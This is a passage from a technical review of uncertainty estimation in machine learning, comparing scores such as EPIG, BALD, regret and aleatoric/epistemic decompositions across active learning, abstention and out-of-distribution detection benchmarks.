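Choosing the example with the highest EPIG is equivalent to minimizing the expected log loss on future inputs after a Bayesian update, as calculated from the model's own probabilities. It is therefore a version of expected error reduction that uses those probabilities in place of the true ones and Bayes' rule in place of retraining, and both substitutions can introduce errors.

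The labeler also needs a sample of future inputs, though not their labels. The pool may serve as this sample. If privacy rules forbid sending some photographs to the expert, the labeler can still include them in the sample and get labels for others.

Bickford Smith and colleagues found that EPIG often led to notably better predictions than BALD across a range of datasets and models. The gain was largest when the pool contained many irrelevant inputs, but it persisted when the pool matched the target. In a follow-up, *Making Better Use of Unlabelled Data in Bayesian Active Learning*, Bickford Smith, Foster and Rainforth (2024) trained most of the network on unlabeled data and then used the acquired labels to train only its final part. This gave much better predictions, but the choice of score was still critical.

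Some users have an even narrower target. *Targeted Active Learning for Bayesian Decision-Making* (Filstroff, Sundin and colleagues, 2021) considers a doctor choosing among several treatments for a patient. A label that only improves the forecast for a treatment that is almost certainly not the best doesn't help the doctor choose. The paper's method selects the data expected to be most informative about which treatment is best, and it led to better decisions than existing methods on simulated and real data. It requires retraining for every candidate and every simulated outcome, so the paper recommends it where each new observation is expensive.

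Recent tabular foundation models can test a hypothetical label without retraining. They learn from a large collection of synthetic tables, then handle a new table by taking its labeled rows as part of the input. Testing a label therefore only requires adding a row and running the model again. *When, Where, How* (Frey, 2026) used this to compute the predictive gain for up to 64 candidate rows per round, with every possible label for each. After 100 labels, the method beat the best previous rule on 15 of 20 datasets.

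This method became the best only after the first few dozen labels. Until then, Frey got better results by spreading the labels widely over the table and ignoring the model's uncertainty. The uncertainty of a model trained on very little data gives little indication of what the model would gain from more. So even a labeler with one task and one model may need to change scores partway through.

Frey also tested a much simpler rule, which finds the future rows on which the model is least certain and labels their nearest neighbors in the pool. Its results were statistically indistinguishable from those of the full calculation, and it needed about an eighth of the computation. Uncertainty is useful here, but the rule measures it on the rows the model will have to predict, not on the rows chosen for labeling.

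### What BALD estimates well and badly

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* shows that mutual information is only an estimate of how much uncertainty more data would remove, and sometimes a very bad one. Many researchers treat it as the actual amount because it is the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose the program starts with a uniform prior over the share of seals on an island, from 0 to 1. It gives the next animal a 50% chance of being a seal, so the entropy of its prediction is 0.693 nats. The expected entropy over all possible shares is 0.5 nats, so the mutual information is 0.193 nats. Unlimited data will reduce the prediction's entropy by the full 0.693 nats if all the animals are seals, but won't reduce it at all if half of them are. The estimate of 0.193 is far from the actual reduction in both cases.

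The program's estimate for the next step is exactly right, because the first label reduces the entropy of its beliefs about the share by 0.193 nats whichever label it is. The long-run estimate fails because it depends on the program's guesses about many future labels, and those guesses are still poor.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* reports the same pattern in simple models where exact answers can be computed, trained on 1 to 1,000 observations. BALD was a more accurate estimate of the one-step gain in information about the parameters than of the long-run fall in predictive uncertainty, and both errors shrank with more data. The researchers don't claim this holds in general.

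In some active-learning experiments, predictive entropy estimated long-run reducible uncertainty better than BALD did, but using BALD to choose which examples to label produced a more accurate model. This may be because BALD better estimates how much the next few labels will reduce uncertainty. Active learning adds a little data at a time, so a score like that can work well even if its long-run estimates are wrong.

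### Disagreement about the top class

Hofman and colleagues tried another score, the zero-one version of epistemic uncertainty, which is positive only if the plausible models give different classes the highest probability. They compared it with the log and Brier versions on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on TissueMNIST and BloodMNIST, two sets of medical images. The zero-one version gave the best accuracy for a given number of labels on all three, though it had done worst at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

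They explain that accuracy depends only on the top class, so a label is most useful where the models disagree about that class. The argument is plausible but incomplete, because this score also doesn't account for future inputs. In the earlier example, the score is 0.4 for the thermal picture and 0.2 for the dusk picture, so it leads to the same mistake as BALD. Tidy research datasets probably contain few examples that cause this mistake.

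The evidence is also modest in scale. Hofman and colleagues used small networks with dropout and averaged three runs. Paplhám and colleagues ran a similar comparison on CIFAR-10 with a larger network, starting from 1,000 labels and adding 1,000 in each of nine rounds. Nine of their methods had a separate epistemic score for each loss. The zero-one score beat mutual information for seven of the nine, but the gain in average accuracy was at most 1.8 percentage points and often smaller than the typical variation between runs.

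They also tried total and aleatoric uncertainty under each loss, which made nine scores per method. Zero-one disagreement was the best of the nine for only three methods, and some version of total uncertainty was best for most of the others. The advantage that Hofman and colleagues found may therefore be real but small, and specific to certain models and datasets.

### Labeling by the true regret

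All of these scores are estimates, so a poor result might only mean that the estimate was poor. Paplhám and colleagues ruled out this explanation by choosing which images to label according to the true regret, which is how far the current network is from the best possible prediction. They could calculate it for each image in the pool because they used the DCIC collection, in which several people labeled every image, and treated the spread of their answers as the true probabilities. True regret is the perfect score for the epistemic reject option, where a program abstains if another predictor could do much better.

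On most of the seven datasets, the network started with 500 labels and received 500 more in each of eight rounds. The table shows accuracy averaged over the rounds for the four datasets on which the researchers also tested ordinary scores with one label per image.

| Dataset | Random choice | True regret | Best ordinary score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiceBone | 77.1% | 77.5% | 79.1% |
| Pig | 51.0% | 47.7% | 51.3% |
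| Plankton | 87.2% | 85.6% | 88.7% |
| Turkey | 81.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The last column shows only the best of the nine ordinary scores, which makes them look better than they generally are. But across all nine, and including the runs in which the network learned from the full spread of answers, ordinary scores such as entropy did better than the true regret in 79 of 81 comparisons. With one label per image, the true regret did worse than random choice in every run on six of the seven datasets, but with the full spread it stayed within 3% of random choice.

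The failure was worst in the early rounds. The true regret had a lower average than random choice on six datasets, but on four of them it was ahead by the last round. Someone with a large labeling budget who cares only about the final program might therefore judge it less harshly.

The setup also put the true regret at some disadvantage. Paplhám and colleagues computed it under log loss but judged the result by accuracy. They added labels in large batches, so the network may have received many similar images at once. And when the network learned from one label per image, that label could not show how divided the annotators were, so training on it could not remove all of the regret for which the image was chosen.

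The results were more favorable on APPA-REAL, a set of about 7,600 face photographs, each with many people's guesses of the person's age. When the network learned from the full spread of guesses, choosing examples by true regret beat random choice for all fourteen methods, though ten of them did even better with their own epistemic or total estimate. When the network learned from one label per face, choosing by true regret beat choosing by the epistemic estimate for ten of the fourteen. A single label may have been enough because it was the median guess, which is the prediction that minimizes the absolute error used to judge the result.

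These results show that an estimate can be perfect for one epistemic task and poor for another. A researcher who used the DCIC experiments to rank epistemic estimates would have placed true regret itself below plain entropy. The datasets are small, with a few thousand images in some cases and three to five runs each, so they don't show that true regret is always a bad guide to labeling. But the regret on an image measures only how wrong the program is on that image, and the labeler needs to know how much labeling it would reduce the program's errors on other images. Better estimates of regret would not supply that information.

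## Whether the best method stays the same across tasks

In theory, abstention, out-of-distribution (OOD) detection and active learning each have a different best uncertainty score. This might matter little in practice if one method ranked near the top on all three. Two teams, one in 2024 and one in 2026, tested this by running the same methods on several tasks and comparing the rankings.

### Nineteen methods on shared networks

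Mucsányi and colleagues reimplemented nineteen methods so that differences in code or network size wouldn't distort the comparison. Twelve, including deep ensembles, dropout and the Laplace method, output a second-order distribution. The other seven, including the Mahalanobis detector, temperature scaling and an ordinary network that served as the baseline, output scores or probabilities directly.

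On ImageNet, every method used the same pretrained ResNet-50, and the baseline reached 78.5% accuracy. Only eighteen of the nineteen methods ran on ImageNet, because one was too unstable and needed too much memory. All nineteen ran on CIFAR-10, using a different network trained from scratch. Each result is an average over five random seeds.

For each second-order method, the researchers tried up to fourteen ways of reducing the distribution to a single score and kept whichever worked best on the task, so a method that did well on two tasks may have needed a different score for each. They also chose learning rates and similar settings by how well each method detected errors, so tuning a method for another task might have improved its results there.

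The thirteen "tasks" are thirteen measures. Four concern the chance that an answer is right, three concern abstention, four compare a method's output with the spread of labels that people gave, and the other two are OOD detection and accuracy. Some of these overlap heavily. For example, error detection had a correlation of 0.98 with one accuracy-adjusted measure of abstention, so anyone who needs only those two can treat them as one task. Most of the main measures correlated at least moderately, but OOD detection was an exception.

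The choice of method made little difference to error detection and abstention. Most methods detected errors on ImageNet about as well as the ordinary network, and newer methods did no better than dropout or deep ensembles. Accuracy averaged over all levels of abstention was above 91% for every method except the Mahalanobis detector, and only a few methods beat the ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, the same average was above 99%.

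Mucsányi and colleagues call this performance saturated, but that doesn't mean the ImageNet task is solved. A network with 78.5% accuracy would average 97.5% if it ranked every error below every right answer. The methods have converged on similar results below that limit, though noise makes part of the gap impossible to close.

### Why regret needs several labels per image

Paplhám and colleagues noticed that earlier benchmarks had never measured regret, although mutual information and similar scores are estimates of it. Ordinary datasets have only one label per image, so they can't be used to measure regret.

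Suppose the charity's program gives a photograph a 60% chance of showing a penguin, and the one available label is "penguin". The log loss is −ln 0.6 = 0.511 nats, but the regret depends on what share of experts would choose that label, which a single label doesn't show. If every expert would call it a penguin, the best possible predictor would have zero loss, so all 0.511 nats are regret. If only 60% would, the program's probabilities are already the best possible and the regret is zero.

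Researchers can test selective prediction on ordinary data because it depends on total loss, and the luck of individual labels averages out over many images. To test how well a score identifies regret, they need several labels for each image, because each image has its own unknown split of opinion that adding more images doesn't reveal.

Paplhám and colleagues used CIFAR-10H, the DCIC collection and the APPA-REAL age estimates, and treated the spread of people's answers as the true probabilities, which is only an approximation. With fifty labels on a picture that could be either of two classes, even a perfect program would show an average regret of about 0.01 nats by chance, and with ten labels about 0.05. One ordinary network with dropout had a mean regret of 0.34 nats on CIFAR-10H, so chance probably matters little there, but it matters more where there are fewer labels. Regret also appears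 high when the annotators all make the same mistake and the program gets the picture right.

Repeated labels can expose other hidden failures. Conformal prediction outputs a set of classes for each input, built so that the sets contain the right class for a chosen share of inputs, such as 90%. Hofman and colleagues tested four versions on MiceBone, one of the DCIC datasets. All four met the 90% target overall, but their sets covered at least 90% of the annotators' votes on only 74% to 79% of images. The version with the smallest sets did worst on this per-image check and the one with the largest sets did best, so the best version depends on whether small sets or per-image coverage matters more.

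### How far the tasks agree

Paplhám and colleagues tested fourteen methods, plus a fifteenth on DCIC only. Unlike Mucsányi and colleagues, they used each method's own epistemic estimate for every task in the main comparison, so their study is a closer test of whether one estimate can serve them all. They used the same trained networks throughout, except in active learning, where they retrained nearly 22,000 models.

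For the regret task, the researchers average the regret on the answered inputs over all levels of abstention. They rescale the result so that 0 means a perfect ordering and 1 a random one, which stops a method from ranking first just because its predictions are better. They adjust the selective prediction scores in the same way.

The table shows the rank correlations between the resulting rankings of methods. The DCIC column gives medians over five datasets and leaves out three others, where regret rankings did not agree reliably across seeds.

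| Rankings compared | CIFAR-10H | DCIC | APPA-REAL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regret, two seeds | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Regret and selective prediction | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Regret and near OOD detection | 0.18 | – | 0.64 |
| Regret and far OOD detection | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Regret and active learning | 0.18 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| Far OOD detection and active learning | 0.35 | −0.21 | 0.31 |
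| Near and far OOD detection | 0.92 | – | 0.74 |

"Near" unfamiliar images resemble the training data, as CIFAR-100 pictures resemble those in CIFAR-10, and "far" ones differ more obviously, as house numbers do.

On CIFAR-10H, regret and selective prediction rank the same method higher in 85 of the 91 possible pairs of methods. Regret and near OOD detection do so in 50, when chance would give 45 or 46. That slight agreement depends on NatPN, an evidential network that came last on both tasks. Its AUROC of 0.256 means that it usually rated familiar images as stranger than unfamiliar ones. Without NatPN, the correlation between regret and OOD detection falls from 0.18 to −0.03 for near images and from 0.04 to −0.20 for far ones.

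Paplhám and colleagues note that with only fourteen methods, a correlation below 0.53 can't be distinguished from zero. A rough 95% range for the figure of 0.18 runs from −0.4 to 0.65. That still excludes anything like the 0.93 between two seeds, so noise in the regret ranking can't explain the low agreement. The correlation between regret and active learning was also low across nine datasets, never above 0.46 and negative on five.

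APPA-REAL is the best case for treating regret and OOD detection as one task, but the agreement there depends on the training labels. When the networks learned from one label per face instead of the full spread of guesses, the two agreement scores fell from 0.64 and 0.47 to 0.17 and 0.02, although the regret ranking stayed stable across seeds. The methods were also poor at detecting the near-OOD images, which were drawings, dolls and animals, with AUROCs between 0.480 and 0.675. A simple classifier trained on the same features to separate these images from the faces reached 0.983, though partly by picking up differences in style between the two sources.

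Regret and selective prediction rank methods very similarly only where the program's loss and its regret rank inputs alike. On Treeversity#6, a set of tree photographs, the correlation between the two rankings of methods was 0.25 after training on the full spread of labels. It was 0.98 after training on one label per image, so testing only those networks would have suggested that the tasks were interchangeable.

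Agreement with active learning is also low because the regret measure is adjusted for the quality of the predictions, whereas active learning is judged by the accuracy of the resulting classifier. Paplhám and colleagues compared 31 ways of choosing labels for the same kind of network. Under Brier loss, success at active learning correlated at 0.98 with low average regret in the retrained networks, but at only 0.47 with how well an uncertainty score ranked images by regret. Under log loss, the correlations were 0.76 and 0.17. An active-learning benchmark therefore measures what the labeler wants but is a weak test of whether a score identifies the inputs where the program does worse than it could.

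### The same task on different data

A ranking may not hold across datasets even when the task stays the same. Mucsányi and colleagues compared their rankings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, treating each pairing of a method with a way of computing its score as a separate entry. The rank correlation between the two datasets was below 0.5 on nine of the thirteen measures, and the best method changed on nine.

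| Measure | Rank correlation, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet |
| --- | --- |
| Calibration error | 0.61 |
| Accuracy averaged over levels of abstention | 0.53 |
| AUROC for errors | 0.52 |
| OOD detection | 0.37 |
| Plain accuracy | 0.22 |
| Agreement with human disagreement | 0.08 |

Besides the dataset, the two experiments differed in their networks, their training procedures and, somewhat, in how their human labels were produced. The low figure for plain accuracy also suggests that many methods were nearly tied, so that small random differences could reorder them. The results therefore don't show that uncertainty estimates in particular fail to transfer. But a method's rank on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence of how it will rank on large photographs, so a useful definition of a task has to include the data.

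The ranking of methods also depends on the loss. On CIFAR-10H, the regret rankings under log, Brier and zero-one loss had correlations of only 0.25 to 0.44 with one another. The zero-one ranking correlated more strongly with the ranking for near OOD detection, at 0.53, than with either of the other regret rankings. Changing the loss can therefore reorder the methods as much as changing the task. The training labels also affect how closely the rankings agree. On DCIC, the median correlation between the log and Brier rankings was 0.40 after training on one label per image and 0.79 after training on the full spread of labels.

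### When a change of rank matters

Rank correlations ignore the size of the differences. The table shows four of the methods that Paplhám and colleagues ran on CIFAR-10, with each method's rank among the fourteen in brackets. SWAG samples networks based on snapshots taken late in training, and DDU is the detector based on feature density. The last column gives average regret over all levels of abstention, without the adjustment for prediction quality.

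| Method | Near OOD detection, AUROC | Active learning, average accuracy | Adjusted regret | Unadjusted regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deep ensemble | 0.902 (1) | 83.1% (1) | 0.478 (8) | 0.136 (3) |
| DDU | 0.899 (2) | 67.3% (13) | 0.438 (5) | 0.156 (4) |
| SWAG | 0.822 (11) | 79.8% (4) | 0.246 (2) | 0.112 (1) |
| Evidential network | 0.861 (5) | 80.7% (3) | 0.153 (1) | 0.814 (14) |

Many changes of rank are too small to matter. The methods in sixth to tenth place at near OOD detection have AUROCs between 0.837 and 0.827. An AUROC that is lower by 0.01 means that the method puts one more in every hundred pairs of a familiar and an unfamiliar image in the wrong order. A gap of 0.01 can be real, since the typical variation between seeds was only 0.002, but the charity's engineer would hardly notice it.

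Choosing a method for its results on one task can greatly reduce accuracy on another. DDU detects unfamiliar images well, but using its density score to pick images for labeling gave an average accuracy of 67.3%, compared with 77.6% for an ordinary network with images chosen at random. The density score accounts for part of the gap, because DDU reached 73.3% when it used the entropy of its predictions instead.

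On the same task, with the same score and networks, the evidential network comes first when the measure is adjusted for the quality of the predictions and last when it isn't. It ranks images by regret very well, but its regret is high to begin with. Its good score doesn't make up for its weak predictions, which was also true of the evidential methods that spotted errors well on ImageNet.

The deep ensemble is the best evidence here for using a single estimate across tasks. With its models' disagreement as the only uncertainty score, it ranked first at near OOD detection and active learning, second at far OOD detection and third on unadjusted regret. It was also the most accurate classifier. An organization that could run five networks would lose little on CIFAR-10 by using this estimate for everything. The ensemble does well across tasks because better predictions help with most of them,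 even when disagreement is not the best score for the task. None of the other methods is as consistent, and the ranking by unadjusted regret correlates at only 0.10 to 0.14 with the rankings for OOD detection and active learning.

Hofman and colleagues' *probly* library makes it easier to check whether a choice like this also works on other data. It converts an existing model from several common machine-learning frameworks into one that represents its uncertainty, computes different uncertainty scores, and evaluates them by task. These steps are separate, so a user can keep the same ensemble and change only the score.

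In their own ImageNet benchmark, deep ensembles and several other methods clearly beat the ordinary network at detecting far OOD images, though the ordinary network had been competitive with them at selective prediction. Active learning results varied by dataset. On CIFAR-10, ensembles clearly beat an ordinary network using margin sampling, which requests labels for the inputs whose two most probable classes are closest in probability. Most of that lead came from better predictions, since ensembles trained on randomly chosen labels already matched that network.

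On two tabular datasets, no method beat an ordinary network with margin sampling, and most failed to beat an ordinary network with points chosen at random for labeling. The strongest methods there only correct a single predictive distribution, so they have no measure of disagreement.

Total uncertainty did consistently better than epistemic uncertainty on the tabular datasets and at least as well on CIFAR-10. A good predictor with a total uncertainty score may therefore be enough for both abstaining and labeling on data like these, even though the two tasks have different best scores in theory. Hofman and colleagues suggest that noise is high near class boundaries, where labels are useful. They add that epistemic uncertainty may have done poorly because of flaws in current estimates rather than in the idea itself. Their pools may also contain few inputs like the charity's blurred photograph,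 which is uncertain but not worth labeling.

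## The split into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Hofman and colleagues suggested that epistemic uncertainty may have done poorly in their active-learning tests because current estimates of it are flawed. But an estimate is flawed only if it misses some true value, and researchers don't agree on what that value is. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, sort the literature into several schools of thought, some of which give opposite answers to problems simple enough to work out by hand.

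### A coin that always lands the same way

Suppose an island has either only seals or only penguins, and the program assigns each case a probability of 1/2. The share of seals is then either 0 or 1. The table compares this assignment with complete ignorance, where every share is equally likely, and with certainty that half the animals are seals.

| Belief about the share of seals | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
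| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exactly 0 or exactly 1 (the coin) | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Anything from 0 to 1 (ignorance) | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 |
| Exactly one half | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

Total entropy is the same in every row because it depends only on the average prediction, which is always 50%. Mutual information, which measures disagreement between the candidates, is at its maximum for the coin because one candidate gives a seal 100% probability and the other gives a penguin 100%.

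Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, consider this the wrong answer. A learner who has narrowed the possible shares down to two knows more than nothing, they argue, so a learner who knows nothing should be at least as uncertain. They propose rules for any measure of epistemic uncertainty, including these:

- It is zero when the learner is certain of the probabilities.
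- It is highest under complete ignorance.
- It does not fall when a belief spreads out around the same average.
- It does not change when a belief shifts up or down but keeps its shape.

The table shows that mutual information isn't highest under complete ignorance. It also breaks the rule that shifting a belief without changing its spread should leave epistemic uncertainty unchanged. Mutual information is 0.027 nats if every share from 0.3 to 0.7 is equally likely, but 0.047 nats if every share from 0.6 to 1 is equally likely. The Brier version of epistemic uncertainty is 0.027 in both cases, so whether a measure obeys this rule depends on the loss used to define it.

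Under the rules, the coin has the highest possible epistemic uncertainty, although Kirchhof and colleagues read them as making it close to zero because only two candidates remain. If we start from complete ignorance, which has the highest possible value, and replace each possible share s with 1 with probability s, and with 0 otherwise, the belief spreads out while its average stays the same, and the result is the coin. The rules don't allow this spreading to lower the uncertainty, so the coin must be at least as uncertain as complete ignorance. Wimmer and colleagues also consider a stricter rule, under which spreading out must raise the uncertainty, but this contradicts the rule about complete ignorance. Counting the remaining candidates gives the coin a low value, so it breaks the rules.

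Both answers are useful, for different tasks. A labeler who wants the most informative next photograph should prefer the coin, because one label yields 0.693 nats there and only 0.193 under complete ignorance. Someone budgeting for a whole survey will rank complete ignorance higher, because the coin needs one label, while an unknown share near one half needs about 100 to estimate within 10 percentage points. A third school measures epistemic uncertainty by the density of the training data, as the DDU detector does, so its answer depends on how many similar photographs the program has seen, not on the two candidates.

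Wimmer and colleagues also doubt that the two parts should add up to the total. Suppose total and epistemic uncertainty have the same maximum, and both reach it when the learner has no information. The difference between them, the aleatoric part, must then be zero, even though the island might really be half seals and half penguins. They conclude that total minus epistemic uncertainty is at best a lower bound on the true noise. The usual entropy split gives 0.5 nats here instead of zero, but that is an average over all possible shares of seals, and the true figure could be anything from 0 to 0.693 nats.

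### A straight line fitted to a curve

The word "aleatoric" causes a similar dispute. Suppose an outcome equals x² plus noise with a variance of 0.01, and x is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1. With unlimited data, a program that can fit only straight lines will settle on a flat line at 1/3. Its mean squared error is then 0.099, of which 0.01 comes from the noise and 0.089 from fitting a straight line to a curve.

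One school defines aleatoric uncertainty as the error that the best model of the chosen kind still makes after unlimited data, so all of the 0.099 is aleatoric. Kirchhof and colleagues point out that anyone who holds that epistemic uncertainty must vanish with unlimited data has to accept this answer. The other school counts only the noise that no model could predict as aleatoric. It calls 0.01 aleatoric and 0.089 epistemic, because fitting a parabola would remove the 0.089.

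Hüllermeier and Waegeman take the second view. They divide epistemic uncertainty into model uncertainty, which comes from choosing the wrong kind of model, and approximation uncertainty, which comes from not finding the best model of that kind. More data reduces only approximation uncertainty. They think neural networks have essentially no model uncertainty, because such networks can represent almost any function, but tend to have high approximation uncertainty.

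The choice of definition can affect what people do next. If an ensemble of straight lines is trained on a lot of data, the lines will almost coincide, so their disagreement will be close to zero. At x = 1 they will all be too low by about 2/3. If the models also estimate the noise variance, their estimate will be about 0.099, ten times the true value. A user who takes this figure to be irreducible will not try to reduce an error that a better model would remove.

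Regret follows the second school, because Paplhám and colleagues compare a program with the best possible predictor of any kind, which means that regret includes errors from an unsuitable model and from imperfect training. Mutual information, which measures how much the candidate models disagree, equals expected regret under log loss only if one of those models is right. When every candidate is a straight line and the truth is a curve, low disagreement does not indicate how large the regret is.

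### What the modeler is willing to change

Measuring more about each object can reduce even noise. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example of two classes that overlap when the program has one measurement of each object and separate completely when it has two. Similarly, nobody can tell from the charity's blurred photograph whether it shows a penguin or a seal, but the camera's location might make the answer clear. The uncertainty is aleatoric for a program that receives only pictures, and it becomes epistemic once the charity considers recording locations. However, a program with more inputs needs more data to learn from.

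Hüllermeier and Waegeman quote Armen Der Kiureghian and Ove Ditlevsen, who wrote in a 2009 discussion of engineering risk that the two concepts "only make unambiguous sense" within a particular model. According to Kirchhof and colleagues, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen concluded that modelers choose the labels subjectively and thereby tell others which uncertainty they intend to reduce. The charity can call the uncertainty about the blurred photograph epistemic if it plans to record locations, or aleatoric if it has ruled that out.

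No experiment can settle the dispute about the straight line, because both schools agree on every number and differ only on whether the modeler may switch to a parabola. But a researcher testing an estimator needs a definite target, and the modeler's intentions provide one only once someone writes them down.

### Seven quantities under two names

According to *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, researchers have used the two words for at least seven different quantities, four called aleatoric and three called epistemic, and often treat them as the same. Suppose the program starts with no information about the share of seals. All of its training labels will come from an island with only seals, but its evaluators will test it on an island where half the animals are seals. The seven quantities are then as follows, in nats.

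| Name | Quantity | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aleatoric | Entropy of the program's prediction after unlimited training data | 0 |
| Aleatoric | Entropy of the training labels | 0 |
| Aleatoric | Entropy of the evaluation labels | 0.693 |
| Aleatoric | Expected entropy, given the program's current beliefs | 0.500 |
| Epistemic | Fall in the prediction's entropy after unlimited training data | 0.693 |
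| Epistemic | Entropy of the current belief about the share of seals | 0 |
| Epistemic | Mutual information | 0.193 |

The current belief has zero entropy even though the program has no information. This is because the entropy of a continuous quantity is zero when the belief is spread evenly over an interval of length 1, and negative for narrower intervals. Uncertainty about a neural network's weights can also overstate the uncertainty about its predictions, because many different sets of weights can give the same predictions.

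The paper proposes to replace the two words with a definition of what new data can reduce:

reducible uncertainty = current uncertainty − expected uncertainty after unlimited new data

The remainder is irreducible. "Uncertainty" here means the lowest loss the program can expect from its decision, so the definition requires a loss function. It also requires a learning method, which turns data into predictions, and a source of new data. Changing any of these can change the answer:

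- **Loss.** If the program is torn between a 90% and a 60% chance of a seal, learning which is right lowers its log-loss uncertainty on average but not its zero-one uncertainty, since it will name the seal either way.
- **Learning method.** Under squared error, the irreducible uncertainty in the example of the curve is about 0.099 for a program that fits straight lines and 0.01 for one that fits parabolas. Both figures are correct, so the two schools have nothing left to argue about.
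- **Source of data.** If the expert labels only daytime photographs, the program may remain uncertain about night ones forever. Labels for night photographs would reduce that uncertainty.

The source stops mattering only under strict conditions, such as a correct model, exact Bayesian updates and data that densely cover all possible inputs.

Reducible uncertainty can also be negative. Suppose the program gives penguin a probability of 0.9 for a kind of photograph that experts label as penguin half the time and seal the other half. The program's uncertainty under log loss is 0.325 nats. With enough labels, it will learn the true share, and its uncertainty will rise to 0.693. But its actual loss will fall from 1.204 to 0.693, so the labels are well worth having. The value of buying data therefore depends on how much the data will reduce the loss, which can differ greatly from how much it will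 reduce the uncertainty.

Nobody has unlimited data, so the paper suggests putting less weight on this decomposition and instead estimating the effect of a specific number of new labels. This still requires predicting the labels and often approximating how the program will learn from them. The errors in both steps are likely to grow with the number of labels.

### Two estimates that rank images alike

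Separate aleatoric and epistemic estimates are useful only if they differ in practice. In their 2024 benchmark, Mucsányi and colleagues compared the two estimates from the entropy split for the twelve methods that output a second-order distribution. The rank correlation between the estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99 on ImageNet, and at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve methods on CIFAR-10. The Bregman decomposition, another way of splitting the uncertainty, also gave highly correlated estimates.

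Some of this correlation comes from the data. ImageNet has fewer training examples in regions where images are ambiguous, so the models have learned less about them. To estimate how much correlation is unavoidable, Mucsányi and colleagues compared the spread of human labels for each image with the models' epistemic estimates from the Bregman decomposition. The correlation was at most 0.45. They concluded that the decomposition formulas cause the much higher correlations.

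They also found a less correlated pair. The Mahalanobis detector's score, used as the epistemic estimate, had a correlation of only 0.15 with an ordinary network's output, used as the aleatoric estimate. The Mahalanobis score did not correlate with human disagreement about labels, whereas almost all the other methods did, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.46.

The correlations of 0.45 and 0.15 are both less informative than they look. The 0.45 relies on the models' estimates of epistemic uncertainty, and errors in those estimates would normally weaken the correlation, so the true value may be higher. A low correlation is easy to achieve, because a random score is uncorrelated with any other. The pair with a correlation of 0.15 is promising because each score is useful for some task, though the Mahalanobis score was best at detecting corrupted images only at the severity it was tuned for.

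Experiments by Wimmer and colleagues give more direct evidence that the estimates mix the two sources. They trained classifiers on between 1% and 100% of the available images. The true noise stays the same as the training set grows, so a good aleatoric estimate should settle at a fixed level. Because the aleatoric and epistemic parts must add up to the total uncertainty, the researchers expected the aleatoric estimate to approach that level from below. In three of four cases, it started high and fell. They also shrank images to 3 by 3 pixels and smaller, which sharply reduced accuracy. The aleatoric estimates generally rose, as they should. The researchers expected the epistemic estimates to rise somewhat too, but these mostly stayed very low.

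How the program represents its uncertainty can also affect whether a change in the data looks partly aleatoric or almost purely epistemic. Wimmer and colleagues trained classifiers on rectangles and then showed them other polygons. Both the aleatoric and epistemic estimates rose when they used an ensemble, but almost only the epistemic estimate rose when they used a Laplace approximation.

### Why correlation alone proves little

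In 2026 Paplhám and colleagues replied that the true components may themselves be highly correlated. The repeated labels in CIFAR-10H let them calculate the noise and the regret for each image. Under log loss, the two had a median rank correlation of 0.87 across methods. If a program makes most of its avoidable errors on ambiguous images, accurate estimates of the two components will rank images similarly.

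Suppose, for example, that the program estimates the share of seals for each kind of photograph from n labels of that kind, and the true share is t. Under Brier loss, the noise is 2t(1 − t) and the expected regret is 2t(1 − t)/n. With 100 labels per kind, an evenly split kind has a noise of 0.5 and an expected regret of 0.005, while a kind that is 90% seals has a noise of 0.18 and an expected regret of 0.0018. Expected regret is always a hundredth of the noise, so perfect estimates of the two would have a rank correlation of 1. Their rankings can differ only if some kinds of photograph have more labels than others.

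The reply doesn't show that the estimates on ImageNet are good. Paplhám and colleagues did not test ImageNet, and the correlation between the true components varies greatly. On CIFAR-10H, it was 0.86 under Brier loss and 0.22 under zero-one loss. On the DCIC datasets, for networks trained on the full spread of annotators' labels, it ranged from −0.16 to 0.62 under log loss. A correlation of 0.9 between two estimates could therefore be right on one dataset and badly wrong on another. The only way to tell is to compare the estimates with the true components, which requires several labels per image.

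### Whether the pair improves real choices

Paplhám and colleagues propose to judge a pair of estimates by what someone can do with it. Their measure, the Pareto gap, concerns programs that may abstain. Three quantities matter to the user, namely the share of inputs the program declines to answer, its average loss on the rest and its average regret on the rest. Improving one of these may worsen another. For every way of trading them off, the best score is a weighted sum of the true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, so a perfect pair of estimates could serve every user. The gap measures how far a real pair falls short:

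1. Use the true components to find the best achievable combinations of the three quantities. The researchers do this for 51 different weights and every possible level of abstention.
2. Combine the method's two estimates with many different weights, including negative ones, and record the combinations they achieve.
3. For each best combination, find the nearest one that the method achieves, counting only the quantities on which the method is worse. Average these distances.
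4. Divide by the distance for a random ordering, so that 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than random.

Loss and regret are fractions of their values when the program answers everything. Suppose the best combination has an abstention rate of 20%, a loss of 0.50 and a regret of 0.30. If the method's nearest combination has the same abstention rate, a loss of 0.53 and a regret of 0.34, the distance between them is √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05.

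Recomputing the gap with only one estimate shows whether the second one helps. The table gives results for five methods on CIFAR-10H under log loss. The last column shows the smallest gap from using the aleatoric estimate alone, the epistemic estimate alone, or their plain sum.

| Method | Correlation of its two estimates | Pareto gap with both | Smallest gap with one score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
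| Evidential network | 0.999 | 0.064 | 0.066 |
| SWAG | 0.946 | 0.132 | 0.133 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.772 | 0.262 | 0.269 |
| DDU | 0.643 | 0.264 | 0.318 |
| NatPN | −0.625 | 0.280 | 0.348 |

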